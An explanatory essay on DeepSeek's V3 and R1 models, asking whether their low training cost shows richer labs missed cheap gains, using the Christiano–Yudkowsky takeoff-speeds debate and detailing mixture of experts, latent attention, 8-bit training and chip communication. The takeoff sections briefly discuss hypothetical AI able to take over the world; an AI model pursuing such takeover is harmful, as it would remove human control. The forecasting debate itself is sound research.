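# DeepSeek and the efficiency of AI research: did richer labs miss cheap gains?

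## The claim that heavy investment leaves few cheap gains

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the programs behind chatbots. It released the models V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. On some tests, both came close to the best American models of the time. DeepSeek said that training V3 cost about $6 million, far less than most observers thought its American rivals were spending. It trained V3 while US export rules banned the sale of the most capable AI chips to China.

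People had argued for years about whether to expect a lab with far less computing power to find savings that richer labs had missed. One common reason for expecting AI to improve steadily, without sudden leaps, is that many rich companies are searching for improvements at once, so a large and cheap one can't go undiscovered for long. If DeepSeek did find savings that those companies had missed, that argument looks weaker. But costs were falling everywhere, and DeepSeek may simply have followed the trend, or it may have saved money by learning from models that others had paid to develop. Choosing among these explanations requires a version of the argument precise enough to be tested.

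### Christiano's argument

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how abruptly AI would change the world. In this debate, "takeoff" means the period between AI that is merely useful and AI that transforms everything. Some people expected one small group to make a breakthrough and leave everyone else behind. Christiano expected continuous acceleration across many actors, and he proposed an economic test for it, which was that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. This is called the "slow" view, although doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

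He argues, roughly, that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would be worth a fortune, and people will pay for it as soon as they can. If someone can raise X dollars to train an AI powerful enough to take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to raise half of X, train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and collect six months of enormous profits. He therefore expects AI to improve in a series of steps, each of which somebody had a motive to take, rather than in one leap.

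The claim could fail if AI depended on a "secret sauce", a single insight without which nothing works. Christiano thought that there had been few of these in the history of technology, and that AI applications so far had depended only a little on key insights. The usual counterexample is the human brain, which is built much like a chimpanzee's, yet humans reached the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the general usefulness that engineers want from AI, so usefulness could jump by accident, whereas engineers will be working on it directly. Things that many people are trying hard to improve mostly don't change so suddenly.

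That last idea is the one relevant to DeepSeek. The economist Robin Hanson had defended gradual progress long before Christiano, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's essay as a return to some of Hanson's arguments with new ones added. A commenter on *Foom and doom 1*, a later essay in the same dispute, applied the same reasoning to AI systems that are not language models.

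Christiano stated the claim most plainly in September 2021, when he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher who expects a much more sudden takeoff, argued about the essay in an online chat over several days. Christiano said that a technology is easier to improve when people have spent little on it than when they have spent a lot, and that the leading teams had already found the easiest improvements. He guessed that spending on the relevant technologies was perhaps $1 billion a year, and he expected it to grow until skilled people, rather than money, were in short supply. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the conversation, made roughly the same point statistically. He argued that with thousands or millions of contributors, the law of large numbers makes overall progress smoother, as long as it doesn't depend too heavily on a few big ideas.

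Both men kept returning to the example of Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's lab DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players. Expert forecasters had put the chance of this at about 20%. Christiano calculated how far ahead of the trend DeepMind was. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates playing strength, and DeepMind's later system AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is sixteen years of ordinary progress in about five. After adjusting for faster hardware and a way of measuring that overstated the gain, he estimated that AlphaZero was perhaps ten years ahead of schedule. He conceded that this was a big jump but did not think it hurt his view, because before DeepMind the field consisted of individual programmers and hardly anyone had spent serious money on it.

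### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that heavy investment in a field can still leave promising approaches underfunded. Many firms were investing billions in better software in the years before AlphaGo, but none had a medium-sized team with that much computing power building something like it. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny share of all spending on transport. He thought advances very often came from areas with too little investment for two groups to be trying the same thing.

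Yudkowsky borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term "secret", meaning something that people could know but few yet do. He read Christiano's picture as requiring a world without secrets, where everyone can see which path will be profitable and is already investing in it. He granted that some industries are like this, such as chipmaking, where many small innovations add up to steady yearly gains. But he wanted a reason to think that AI would become such an industry, and he pointed out that even in chipmaking, the Taiwanese firm TSMC had an advantage that rivals with billions to spend lacked.

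His other example was AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He said that many of its pieces had precedents scattered around the field, but only DeepMind knew how to put them together. So a missed gain can be skill in combining well-known ideas, not only a single brilliant idea.

A weakness of Christiano's rule is that it depends on what counts as a "field". Small startups regularly succeed where large companies with every incentive have failed, and an investment industry depends on this. One can always reply that the startup was working in a neglected part of the field, but then the rule predicts little until someone defines that part. DeepSeek illustrates the difficulty. In 2024, training language models was about as crowded as a field can get, but training very large models on chips with slow connections between them was probably much less so, since American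 labs could buy better chips.

Christiano's rule allowed for big gains, including a giant win by a new competitor who improves faster, though he bet that such a competitor would usually appear while still slightly behind. He thought any given important task might see one innovation worth as much as a tenfold larger model, but that most of the progress would come from elsewhere. He would count repeated changes of that size in areas of obvious economic value as evidence for Yudkowsky. He also cited a finding that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had been halving in a bit over a year, and predicted that for other tasks it would tend to fall by less than half each year.

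Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text uses only a small part of the model. DeepSeek later took this design further. Christiano put the move to the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, at about a 3x improvement, and rated mixture of experts somewhat lower. Yudkowsky doubted the figures. They spent much of the chat looking for a bet but did not settle on one there, partly because both would have used the same trend lines to forecast the next few years. Yudkowsky objected that, after the fact, one can always find a trend line that fits what happened.

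### Two claims that can come apart

Christiano's picture combines two claims, and DeepSeek could refute either of them while leaving the other standing.

The scarcity claim is that large, cheap gains rarely stay unclaimed. A gain is unclaimed if well-funded labs could have found or adopted it cheaply but have not.

The diffusion claim is that gains spread fast once someone demonstrates them, so no single lab makes the frontier (the highest capability any lab has reached) jump ahead.

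Suppose every rich lab overlooks a fivefold saving for two years, then a small lab publishes it and everyone is using it by the summer. This would show that heavy investment can leave easy gains unfound, even though ideas spread quickly once published. Now suppose each lab finds only small gains but keeps them to itself. Easy gains would then be scarce, but one lab could still pull ahead as its private gains accumulated, which is roughly how Yudkowsky saw TSMC's position. His deepest worry requires both that labs miss an easy gain and that it doesn't spread in time, because the gain is so large that nobody has time to copy the idea.

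### How to measure a gain

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Most of the adjusting happens in pretraining, where the model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text and each error changes the parameters slightly. Reinforcement learning can follow. In the form relevant here, the model attempts math or programming problems, a checker scores the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. V3 is essentially a pretrained model, and R1 is V3 with a large amount of reinforcement learning added.

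Two units measure the work. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total for a training run is its training compute. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor (the kind of chip on which labs train AI) working for one hour, so 1,000 chips running for ten hours use 10,000 GPU-hours. The units are related as follows:

GPU-hours = total FLOP ÷ (3,600 × FLOP per second that each chip actually delivers)

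A lab can save money by finding a design that needs fewer operations for the same result. It can also keep its chips busier, since chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei uses one term for both kinds of saving, the compute multiplier, which is the factor by which an idea cuts the computation needed to reach a given capability. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million solves 40%, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. A 2x multiplier then gives the 40% model for $5 million, or the 60% model for $50 million. He says frontier labs regularly find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and once in a while 10x. Four 1.2x multipliers combine to about 2.1x. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American rival of DeepSeek,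 and wrote the essay to defend the export controls. Outsiders cannot check his account of what labs find in private.

The same invented numbers show why matching an old capability for less money differs from raising the best capability. Suppose a lab can spend only $10 million but has found a 10x multiplier. It reaches 60%, level with a rival that spent $100 million without the trick. That is a shock for the rival, but the best score in the world is still 60%. The frontier moves when the rival adopts the method. If the curve keeps its shape, the rival's score then rises to 80%, or to about 66% with a 2x multiplier. Amodei expects labs to use their savings this way, to build smarter models for the same money. By his account, V3 was somewhat worse than the best American models, so it is primarily evidence about the price of an existing capability. It bears on the frontier only through what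 richer labs did with its methods.

### The dates

- October 2022: the US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, among them Nvidia's H100.
- October 2023: a second round of rules extends the ban to the H800.
- May 2024: DeepSeek releases V2.
- December 2024: DeepSeek releases V3.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, and Nvidia's shares fall sharply.
- April 2026: DeepSeek releases V4.

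The H800 is the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. It was legal to export for about a year, until the second round, and Amodei thinks DeepSeek's H800s probably arrived during that time. In the formula above, slower links lower the FLOP per second that each chip delivers in a large run, so an H800 owner gains more than an H100 owner from any technique that cuts traffic between chips.

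The table lists what we should expect to see if each claim is true. The second row is the hardest to check, because labs seldom publish what they already know. In the third row, rivals rushing to copy DeepSeek would support diffusion, but would also suggest that they had missed something. A tenfold gain, the threshold Christiano used, is a reasonable definition of "large", though he allowed for an occasional gain of that size.

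| What to look at | If large cheap gains rarely stay unclaimed | If gains spread fast once shown |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gain against trend | DeepSeek's cost is near where the usual yearly fall would have put it. A saving of about 10x beyond that counts against the claim. | No expectation. Large and small gains can both spread. |
| Whether rivals already had the method | Frontier labs had it, or something that saved about as much, or a good reason to leave it alone. | No expectation for the time before DeepSeek published. |
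| Speed of adoption | Rivals change little, because they have little to gain. | Labs that lacked the method use it in their next models. A delay of years counts against the claim. |
| Shape of the frontier curve | The best capability rises in modest steps, none of which traces back to one cheap idea. | Several labs rise together. A long lead for one lab counts against the claim. |

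## How DeepSeek cut training cost, and which methods were new

To save GPU-hours, DeepSeek designed a model that needs much less arithmetic than its size suggests, and did a lot of engineering to keep chips from waiting for one another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes both. Few of the underlying ideas started at DeepSeek. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in pretraining V3 and Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family. Because every lab builds on so much earlier work, the useful question about each method is what DeepSeek added to it.

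### Many small experts

A language model is a stack of similar layers, each with an attention part, where a token gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through every parameter, so computation grows in proportion to model size. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, a post by the research group Epoch AI, gives a rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter per token in pretraining, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

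Mixture of experts lets a model grow without increasing the computation per token. It replaces the feed-forward part with smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few experts it scores highest. The idea dates from the early 1990s. Google researchers led by Noam Shazeer used it in large language models in 2017, and Google's GShard (2020) and Switch Transformer (2021) brought it to the transformer. Those systems sent each token to only one or two experts (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025, *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*).

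DeepSeek published its own version, DeepSeekMoE, in January 2024 and built it into V2 and V3. The design splits each expert into several smaller ones and sends each token to proportionally more of them, so the computation per token stays the same but the router can combine experts in far more ways. In a layer with 32 large experts where each token uses one, the router has 32 options. Splitting each expert into eight and sending each token to eight of the resulting 256 gives the router about 410 trillion options. V3 uses eight experts out of 256. The pool had grown from 64 experts in DeepSeekMoE to 160 in V2, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek’s Next Move*.

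DeepSeek also set aside "shared" experts that process every token. V3 has one in each mixture-of-experts layer. Without shared experts, each specialized expert has to learn the same common knowledge, which wastes parameters. A Microsoft team had tried a similar design in 2022.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, and each token uses 37 billion of them, or about 5.5%. By Epoch AI's calculation, the specialists in V3's 58 mixture layers hold 653 billion of the parameters. Each token uses one in 32 of those specialists, or about 20 billion parameters, plus the roughly 17 billion that every token uses. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

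A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much computation as DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model of the same size, but it would probably also have been better. At equal quality, the reported gain is much smaller. In its January 2024 tests, DeepSeek found that a small model with its new layout matched a GShard-type model that used about 1.5 times as much computation. Those tests measure only the gain from DeepSeek's refinement, not how much mixture of experts itself saves over a dense model, a question Google had raised years before.

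### Keeping the experts equally busy

Routers tend to send more tokens to some experts than to others. An expert that happens to do well early gets more tokens, learns more from them and does better still, while others hardly train. Because different chips hold different experts, the imbalance also overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Google's designs dealt with this through an auxiliary loss, a penalty added to the prediction error during training when the load is uneven. Training must then reduce both the error and the penalty, which can make the model's predictions worse.

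Wang and Kantarcioglu also noticed that the standard penalty can fail to correct uneven loads. It is proportional to the sum of f × P over all experts, where f is the fraction of tokens an expert receives and P is the average score the router gives it. If the router gives every expert the same average score, the sum is the same however uneven the loads are. They suggest investigating why so many labs use the penalty anyway.

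DeepSeek instead gives each expert an adjustable number, called a bias, which the router adds to that expert's score when choosing experts for a token. After each training step, DeepSeek slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. Suppose an overloaded expert scores 0.30 on a token and an underused one scores 0.28. With biases of −0.02 and +0.02, their totals become 0.28 and 0.30, so the token goes to the underused expert. The bias affects only this choice. The layer still weights the experts' outputs by their original scores, so the correction doesn't distort the model's output the way a penalty can.

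Researchers at DeepSeek had published this method in August 2024, a few months before V3. "Without an auxiliary loss" is nearly accurate, but V3 keeps one small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single piece of text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares two 16-billion-parameter models, one with the old penalty and one with biases. The experts in the bias model specialised more clearly by subject, which is a sign of a healthier model but doesn't measure how much computation the method saved.

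### A compressed memory of earlier tokens

V3's attention design, multi-head latent attention, first appeared in V2 in May 2024 and is probably the method most clearly invented by DeepSeek. Most of its benefit comes after training, when the model is in use.

For each token, attention computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. To write the next token, the model compares the latest query with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages their values, giving more weight to the closest matches. Many separate "heads" do this in parallel. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the model writes, so it stores them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them. V3 has 128 heads, with 128 numbers in each key and each value, so storing everything in the standard way would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. With 61 layers and two bytes per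 number, a conversation of 100,000 tokens would need 400 gigabytes, five times the memory of an H800.

Google researchers had found two ways to shrink this cache. In multi-query attention (Shazeer, 2019), all heads share one key and one value. Grouped-query attention (2023) is a compromise in which each group of heads shares a key and a value. Both save memory by storing fewer keys and values, but this lowers quality, more so with multi-query attention.

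DeepSeek's design instead compresses the information the heads use for each token into a single list of 512 numbers and caches only that list. Each head has its own matrix for recovering its keys and values from the list, so the heads can still differ from one another.

Models usually record a token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle that depends on the position. Without the rotation, the recovery matrix can be merged into the query matrix once, in advance, so the model never has to unpack the keys. The rotation prevents this merging, which would add a lot of work at every step. DeepSeek therefore kept position out of the compressed list and put it in a separate key of 64 numbers that all heads share. This brings the cache to 512 + 64 = 576 numbers, or 4.5 times the size of one head, which agrees with the general formula that Wang and Kantarcioglu give for V2.

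| Attention design | Numbers cached per layer and token | Reduction against standard | Cache for 100,000 tokens in a model with V3's 61 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 | 1x | 400 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 | 16x | 25 GB |
| Multi-query | 2 × 128 = 256 | 128x | 3 GB |
| DeepSeek's latent attention | 512 + 64 = 576 | 57x | 7 GB |

The 57-fold cut in cache size is relative to a design that rivals had already stopped using. Grouped-query attention cuts the cache 16-fold from that design, and DeepSeek's method improves on that by about 3.6 times. The published cache sizes fit this. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article on the V3 and R1 reports, gives 70 kilobytes per token for V3, compared with 328 for Qwen 2.5 (from the Chinese company Alibaba) and 516 for Llama 3.1, which both use grouped-query attention. Those gaps are wider than 3.6-fold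 because the largest Qwen and Llama models also have more layers, 80 and 126 against V3's 61.

Multi-query attention needs even less memory than DeepSeek's latent attention, so the case for DeepSeek's design rests on quality. In DeepSeek's tests for V2, latent attention performed better than both of Google's memory-saving designs and better than standard attention. Wang and Kantarcioglu find this surprising, because a compressed list can hold no more information than the keys and values it replaces. They suspect that the separate position key produced the gain, and note that DeepSeek did not publish a test of that part alone. Epoch AI doubts how reliable the V2 results are, but says the design may have contributed to V3's quality. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on where the gains in language models come from, makes the more modest claim that latent attention and the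 later of Google's two designs recovered most of the quality that multi-query attention had lost. On either account, DeepSeek seems to have saved memory while avoiding most of the usual loss of quality.

The shortcut requires more arithmetic, because each head compares its query with 512 compressed numbers for every earlier token, instead of the 128 numbers in a standard head. According to Epoch AI, attention requires as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens in V3, compared with about 50,000 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. DeepSeek accepted the extra computation to save memory, which was scarce when serving long conversations.

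The 57-fold cut in the cache does not itself make pretraining cheaper, because a model needs the cache when it generates text, and in pretraining it processes whole texts at once. Latent attention could make pretraining cheaper only by producing a better model for the same computation, and the evidence for that is contested. It does help with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a lot of text during training.

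### Two predictions per token

Ordinary pretraining trains a model to predict only the next token. Multi-token prediction also trains it to predict tokens further ahead. A Meta team led by Fabian Gloeckle published the method in April 2024, using several output heads to predict the following tokens in parallel from the same internal state. DeepSeek made the predictions sequential by adding a layer that takes the main model's internal state and the next token, and predicts the token after it.

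V3 predicts only one extra token ahead. In training, this second prediction counts for less than the first, with a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion, according to *Primers • DeepSeek V3*, an online guide to the model.

DeepSeek tested the method on two models, with about 16 billion and 229 billion parameters. It trained each with and without the extra layer, then removed the layer before testing so both versions needed the same computation to run. The versions trained with the layer did better on most benchmarks. But Wang and Kantarcioglu object that DeepSeek's comparison leaves out the extra training time. Adding one layer to 61 and running the output stage a second time probably increases training computation by a few percent. The better scores are likely worth the extra computation, but DeepSeek didn't report how many GPU-hours a model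 trained without the layer would need to match them.

The benefit is clearer when the model is in use. If DeepSeek keeps the extra layer, it can use the second prediction as a guess that the main model checks on its next step. The guide gives an acceptance rate of 85 to 90% and 1.8 times as many tokens per second. These figures are consistent, since a step that always yields one token and usually a second produces nearly 1.9 on average, and running the extra layer takes some time.

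### Arithmetic in 8 bits

Labs had mostly trained language models with numbers stored in 16 bits. An H800 can do about twice as many multiplications per second on 8-bit numbers, which also take half the space in memory and half the time to send. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values. Very small numbers round to zero, and rounding errors can accumulate over billions of steps until training goes wrong.

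DeepSeek ran most of the multiplications in 8 bits and limited rounding errors in three ways. First, it gave every strip of 128 numbers, or every 128 × 128 block, its own scale. A single large number can force a whole matrix onto a coarse scale and wipe out its small entries, but with separate scales it affects only its own strip or block. Second, DeepSeek copied running totals into 32-bit storage after every 128 additions, before errors could build up. Third, it kept higher precision for the parts of the model most sensitive to rounding, including the router, the attention step and the final output.

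When DeepSeek trained the same model with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, the 8-bit training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit error, which DeepSeek regards as normal variation between runs. This is perhaps its cleanest result, because the speed gain from 8-bit numbers is already known and the test measured whether they made training worse. A whole run still speeds up by less than 2x, because some of the work stays in higher precision and faster arithmetic doesn't help a chip that is waiting for data.

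Training with 8-bit numbers was a fairly old idea. IBM researchers used it on smaller networks in 2018, and a Microsoft team applied it to large language models in 2023. According to *How DeepSeek Did It*, DeepSeek claims only that V3 was the first open large language model trained this way. The word "open" is needed because a closed lab could have done the same without telling anyone.

### Traffic between the chips

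V3 is too big for one chip, so DeepSeek spread it over 2,048 H800s in groups of eight. Even on the H800, links within a group are three to four times faster than the network between groups. This arrangement suits mixture of experts badly because a token's eight experts are usually on different chips, and its data must travel to all of them and back in every mixture layer.

Epoch AI estimated how long communication between chips could take. Each token is represented by 7,168 two-byte numbers, which have to reach eight experts in each of 58 layers. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that adds up to about 10²⁰ bytes. If everything crossed the slow network at 50 gigabytes per second per chip, sending it to the experts alone would take over 11 days. The results also have to come back, and the backward pass repeats the whole exchange. In total, communication could easily take longer than the entire training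 run, which lasted about 55 days.

DeepSeek reduced the traffic by limiting the router to experts in at most four groups of chips for each token. The token's data then crosses the slow network at most four times, once for each group, and the fast internal links carry it to the individual experts. By the same rough estimate, that would cut the 11 days to less than six.

The rest of the solution was to move data between chips while they were busy computing. Labs commonly split a large model into a pipeline, in which each set of chips holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. The last chips sit idle until the first batch of text reaches them, and the first chips later wait for the error signals to come back. In 2023, researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore found a way to fill many of these gaps. They separated the calculation of error signals, which neighbouring chips need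 immediately, from the calculation of each chip's own adjustments, which can be done when the chip would otherwise be idle.

DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, builds on this. It splits each forward and backward step into computing and sending, and pairs the steps so that one computes while the other's data is being sent. It also feeds text into the pipeline from both ends, which requires the chips to store two copies of the parameters. This two-way flow turned out to be unnecessary, and Wang and Kantarcioglu cite a later procedure from the Sea AI Lab group that removes it.

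All this requires moving data while the chip computes. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 small processors in each H800, about 15%, for communication so that the rest would spend less time waiting. It programmed the reserved processors in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips that most AI developers never use.

Training stability also affects cost. If a large run goes wrong and the lab has to return to an earlier saved version, the computation since then is wasted. *The DeepSeek Series*, an overview of the company's papers, describes such failures as a central worry in DeepSeek's earlier work and especially common in mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier version while training V3.

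Even so, Epoch AI calculated that V3's training run achieved about 23% of the H800's theoretical 8-bit speed, assuming that DeepSeek had the slower of the chip's two variants. Epoch AI wrote that the mystery is "not why it was so cheap but why it was so expensive". It attributes the expense to the difficulty of training mixture-of-experts models efficiently, which makes their savings much smaller on real hardware than on paper. DeepSeek's engineering recovered part of the lost savings.

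### New in public

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their leading models, so outsiders can only tell whether a DeepSeek method is new to the public. Any of these labs may have been using the same method, or a better one, for a year.

| Method | Earliest public source | What DeepSeek added | What tests showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Early 1990s; Google for large language models, 2017 | Many small experts; shared experts (Microsoft had a similar idea in 2022) | Matched an older layout that used about 1.5 times the computation, in small models |
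| Load balancing | Google's penalty, 2017 | Adjustable biases, August 2024 | More specialised experts; no figure for computation saved |
| Smaller key-value cache | Google: multi-query attention, 2019; grouped-query attention, 2023 | Latent attention, May 2024 | Cache 57x smaller than standard and 3.6x smaller than grouped-query with 8 groups; better quality than either in DeepSeek's own tests |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta, April 2024 | Sequential predictions | Better scores on most benchmarks, extra training time not counted; text generation about 1.8x faster |
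| 8-bit training | IBM, 2018; Microsoft for large language models, 2023 | A scale for each small block; frequent 32-bit totals | Training error within 0.25% of a 16-bit run |
| DualPipe schedule | Sea AI Lab, 2023 | Sending overlaps with computing; two-way flow | No separate test of the saving; later work removed the two-way flow |
| Communication between H800s | Long-standing practice in supercomputing | Limit of four groups per token; 20 processors per chip reserved for traffic | No separate test; the whole run reached about 23% of theoretical speed |

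Some readers of the V3 report thought that little of it was new. Interconnects' newsletter article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* relays the complaint that supercomputing specialists, and engineers who use Google's AI chips, had long been doing this kind of optimisation. It responds that V3 is extremely good for the amount of computation used to train it, whoever came up with the methods first. *DeepSeek-V3 & DeepSeek-R1 Technical Reports*, by the research team at the British chip company Graphcore, credits DeepSeek with excellent engineering and incremental improvements to mixture of experts.

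Both judgements fit the table. DeepSeek probably introduced new mechanisms only with latent attention and the bias method, and in each case Google had already identified and partly solved the problem. Elsewhere it refined a published method or made one work at larger scale. Combining all of them in one stable run on 2,048 chips was also an achievement. Yudkowsky's point about AlphaFold 2, that only one lab may know how to combine known methods, may apply here too.

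Epoch AI gave more credit to the architecture. Its researcher Ege Erdil reviewed V3 in *How has DeepSeek improved the Transformer architecture?* (January 2025), published a few days before R1. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), he concluded that latent attention, the changes to mixture of experts and multi-token prediction allowed DeepSeek to release the best open pretrained model of the time with a tenth of the computation of the next best, Llama 3. In a follow-up post on R1, Erdil compared V3 with the smaller, 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which took about twice as much computation and did significantly worse on benchmarks. He attributes the gap to algorithmic progress, since that model lacks many of V3's features.

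The tenfold figure is hard to divide among the methods. DeepSeek ran its published tests on smaller models, one change at a time, and most of them measured quality rather than GPU-hours. No one has published a run of V3 without its improvements. Llama 3 also differed from V3 in its training data, and Graphcore Research notes that DeepSeek is vague about how it chose and prepared its own. Erdil suspects that better data accounts for some of the advantage. If so, the table omits part of what made V3 cheap, and DeepSeek, like closed labs, has kept the details private.

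A comparison with Llama 3 also can't show where DeepSeek stood against labs that don't publish their training details. Erdil had only those labs' released models to compare with V3, and his best guess was that DeepSeek was still about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic in how efficiently its software used computation.

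## The case that richer labs had missed cheap gains

If Erdil was right that DeepSeek trailed OpenAI and Anthropic by about six months, those two labs had missed very little. In January 2025, though, many people concluded that American labs had missed a lot because these labs could buy so many good chips that they had stopped looking hard for ways to use fewer.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made this case on 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell. He thinks that if DeepSeek had owned H100s, it would probably have taken the easier route of training on a larger cluster and skipped most of its work on communication between chips. Nvidia kept selling American labs better systems, so they spent little time on optimisation. In Thompson's words, "the route of least resistance has simply been to pay Nvidia". On this account, any lab could have made the savings,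 but only one that couldn't buy better hardware looked for them.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and investor, had been an early advocate of building larger models. In *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week*, published the same week, he wrote that companies had raised billions by promoting the idea that more capital buys larger and predictably better models, and that the focus on capital had drawn attention away from other ways of making progress. He gave the chip embargo part of the credit for DeepSeek's optimisations.

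Thompson overstates his case when he writes that all of V3's design decisions make sense only for a lab limited to H800s. Labs with H100s could have missed savings only from methods that also help on better chips, and several of DeepSeek's do. Latent attention cuts the memory that a conversation takes up on any chip, and 8-bit arithmetic speeds up an H100 as well. DeepSeek's follow-up paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), treats memory, computing efficiency and link speed as limits of current AI hardware in general. But the four-group limit and the reserved processors are mainly remedies for slow links.

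### Why a rich lab might play safe

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether labs with a tenth of their rivals' computing power can compete, suggests that a rich lab might pass over a good idea because a failed attempt would cost it more. Scarcity pushes labs with little computing power to try risky ideas that could save a lot of computation. A frontier lab's training run may cost many times more, so the lab might keep to proven methods.

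A bigger budget alone doesn't explain why a lab would miss cheap gains. Suppose an idea has an 80% chance of cutting the cost of a run by a fifth and a 20% chance of wasting half the run. A lab planning a $5 million run gains $1 million if the idea works and loses $2.5 million if it fails, for an average gain of $0.3 million. For a $50 million run, these amounts are ten times larger, so the average gain is $3 million. The larger lab may even have more reason to try the idea, because a preliminary test on small models costs both labs about the same.

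So the explanation must involve something besides money. A lab in a close race may care more about avoiding a three-month delay than about cutting its costs by a fifth. It may also be training a larger model than anyone has before. Ideas that work in small models can fail in large ones, and the lab with the largest model can't learn from other labs' failures at that size.

Epoch AI doubts that scarcity makes labs more inventive and thinks the opposite is more likely. AI labs use most of their computing power for experiments, so a lab with more chips can test more ideas. Rich labs also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. OpenAI and Google developed the modern language model and the reasoning model. Barnett found that, among innovations that took significant resources to develop, the computation required doubled each year.

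These points apply better to big ideas than to refinements such as a better way to balance experts, which a lab can test on small models. Even if Epoch AI's mechanism is right, rich labs could still invent more, since a cautious lab could discover a method and leave it out of its largest run.

### Llama 3.1 against DeepSeek-V3

The largest number supporting the missed-gains view comes from a comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, the biggest of Meta's 2024 models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares its training run with DeepSeek's. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, about 11 times the 2.788 million that DeepSeek used on H800s. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, Meta's run would cost about $62 million and DeepSeek's $5.6 million. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, H800s compute as fast as H100s, so an hour on one of Meta's chips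 was worth at least as much, and better chips don't explain DeepSeek's advantage.

DeepSeek ran the pretrained versions of both models through the same tests, along with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives these results, among others:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen 2.5 72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Dense | Dense | Mixture of experts |
| Parameters in total | 405 billion | 72 billion | 671 billion |
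| Parameters each token uses | 405 billion | 72 billion | 37 billion |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 49.0 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 52.8 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 54.9 | 53.0 | 65.2 |
| Factual recall (TriviaQA) | 82.7 | 71.9 | 82.9 |
| Reading comprehension (RACE-Middle) | 74.2 | 68.1 | 67.1 |
| Error in predicting ordinary text (Pile, lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.638 | 0.548 |

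DeepSeek treats scores within 0.3 points of each other as ties. By that rule, V3 beat Llama on 20 of the 31 scored tests, lost on five and tied on six. Most of its wins came in mathematics, programming and Chinese. DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in its training text, which would help on those subjects even if training were no more efficient. Llama did better on reading comprehension and was about 1% better at predicting ordinary text, the task pretraining directly trains. It is fairer to call V3 about as good as Llama than better, and on that basis the elevenfold saving is real.

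The saving comes mainly from the design of the model. Llama uses 10.9 times as many parameters per token as V3, and its training took almost exactly 10.9 times as many GPU-hours. If both models were trained on a similar amount of text, DeepSeek's H800s did about as much arithmetic per hour as Meta's H100s. The chip engineering that Thompson admired therefore let DeepSeek's chips match the hourly output of Meta's, but not exceed it, while training a kind of model that is much harder to spread across chips.

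Google had reported most of that saving years earlier. Sanderson and colleagues warn that the elevenfold figure also reflects different chips and other improvements. They consider a 2021 Google test more reliable, in which a mixture-of-experts model trained about seven times faster than a dense one. They also argue that the design helps most in very large models, so Meta had more to gain from it than almost anyone. Llama 3.1 is therefore better evidence that a rich lab passed up a published gain than that rich labs failed to find one.

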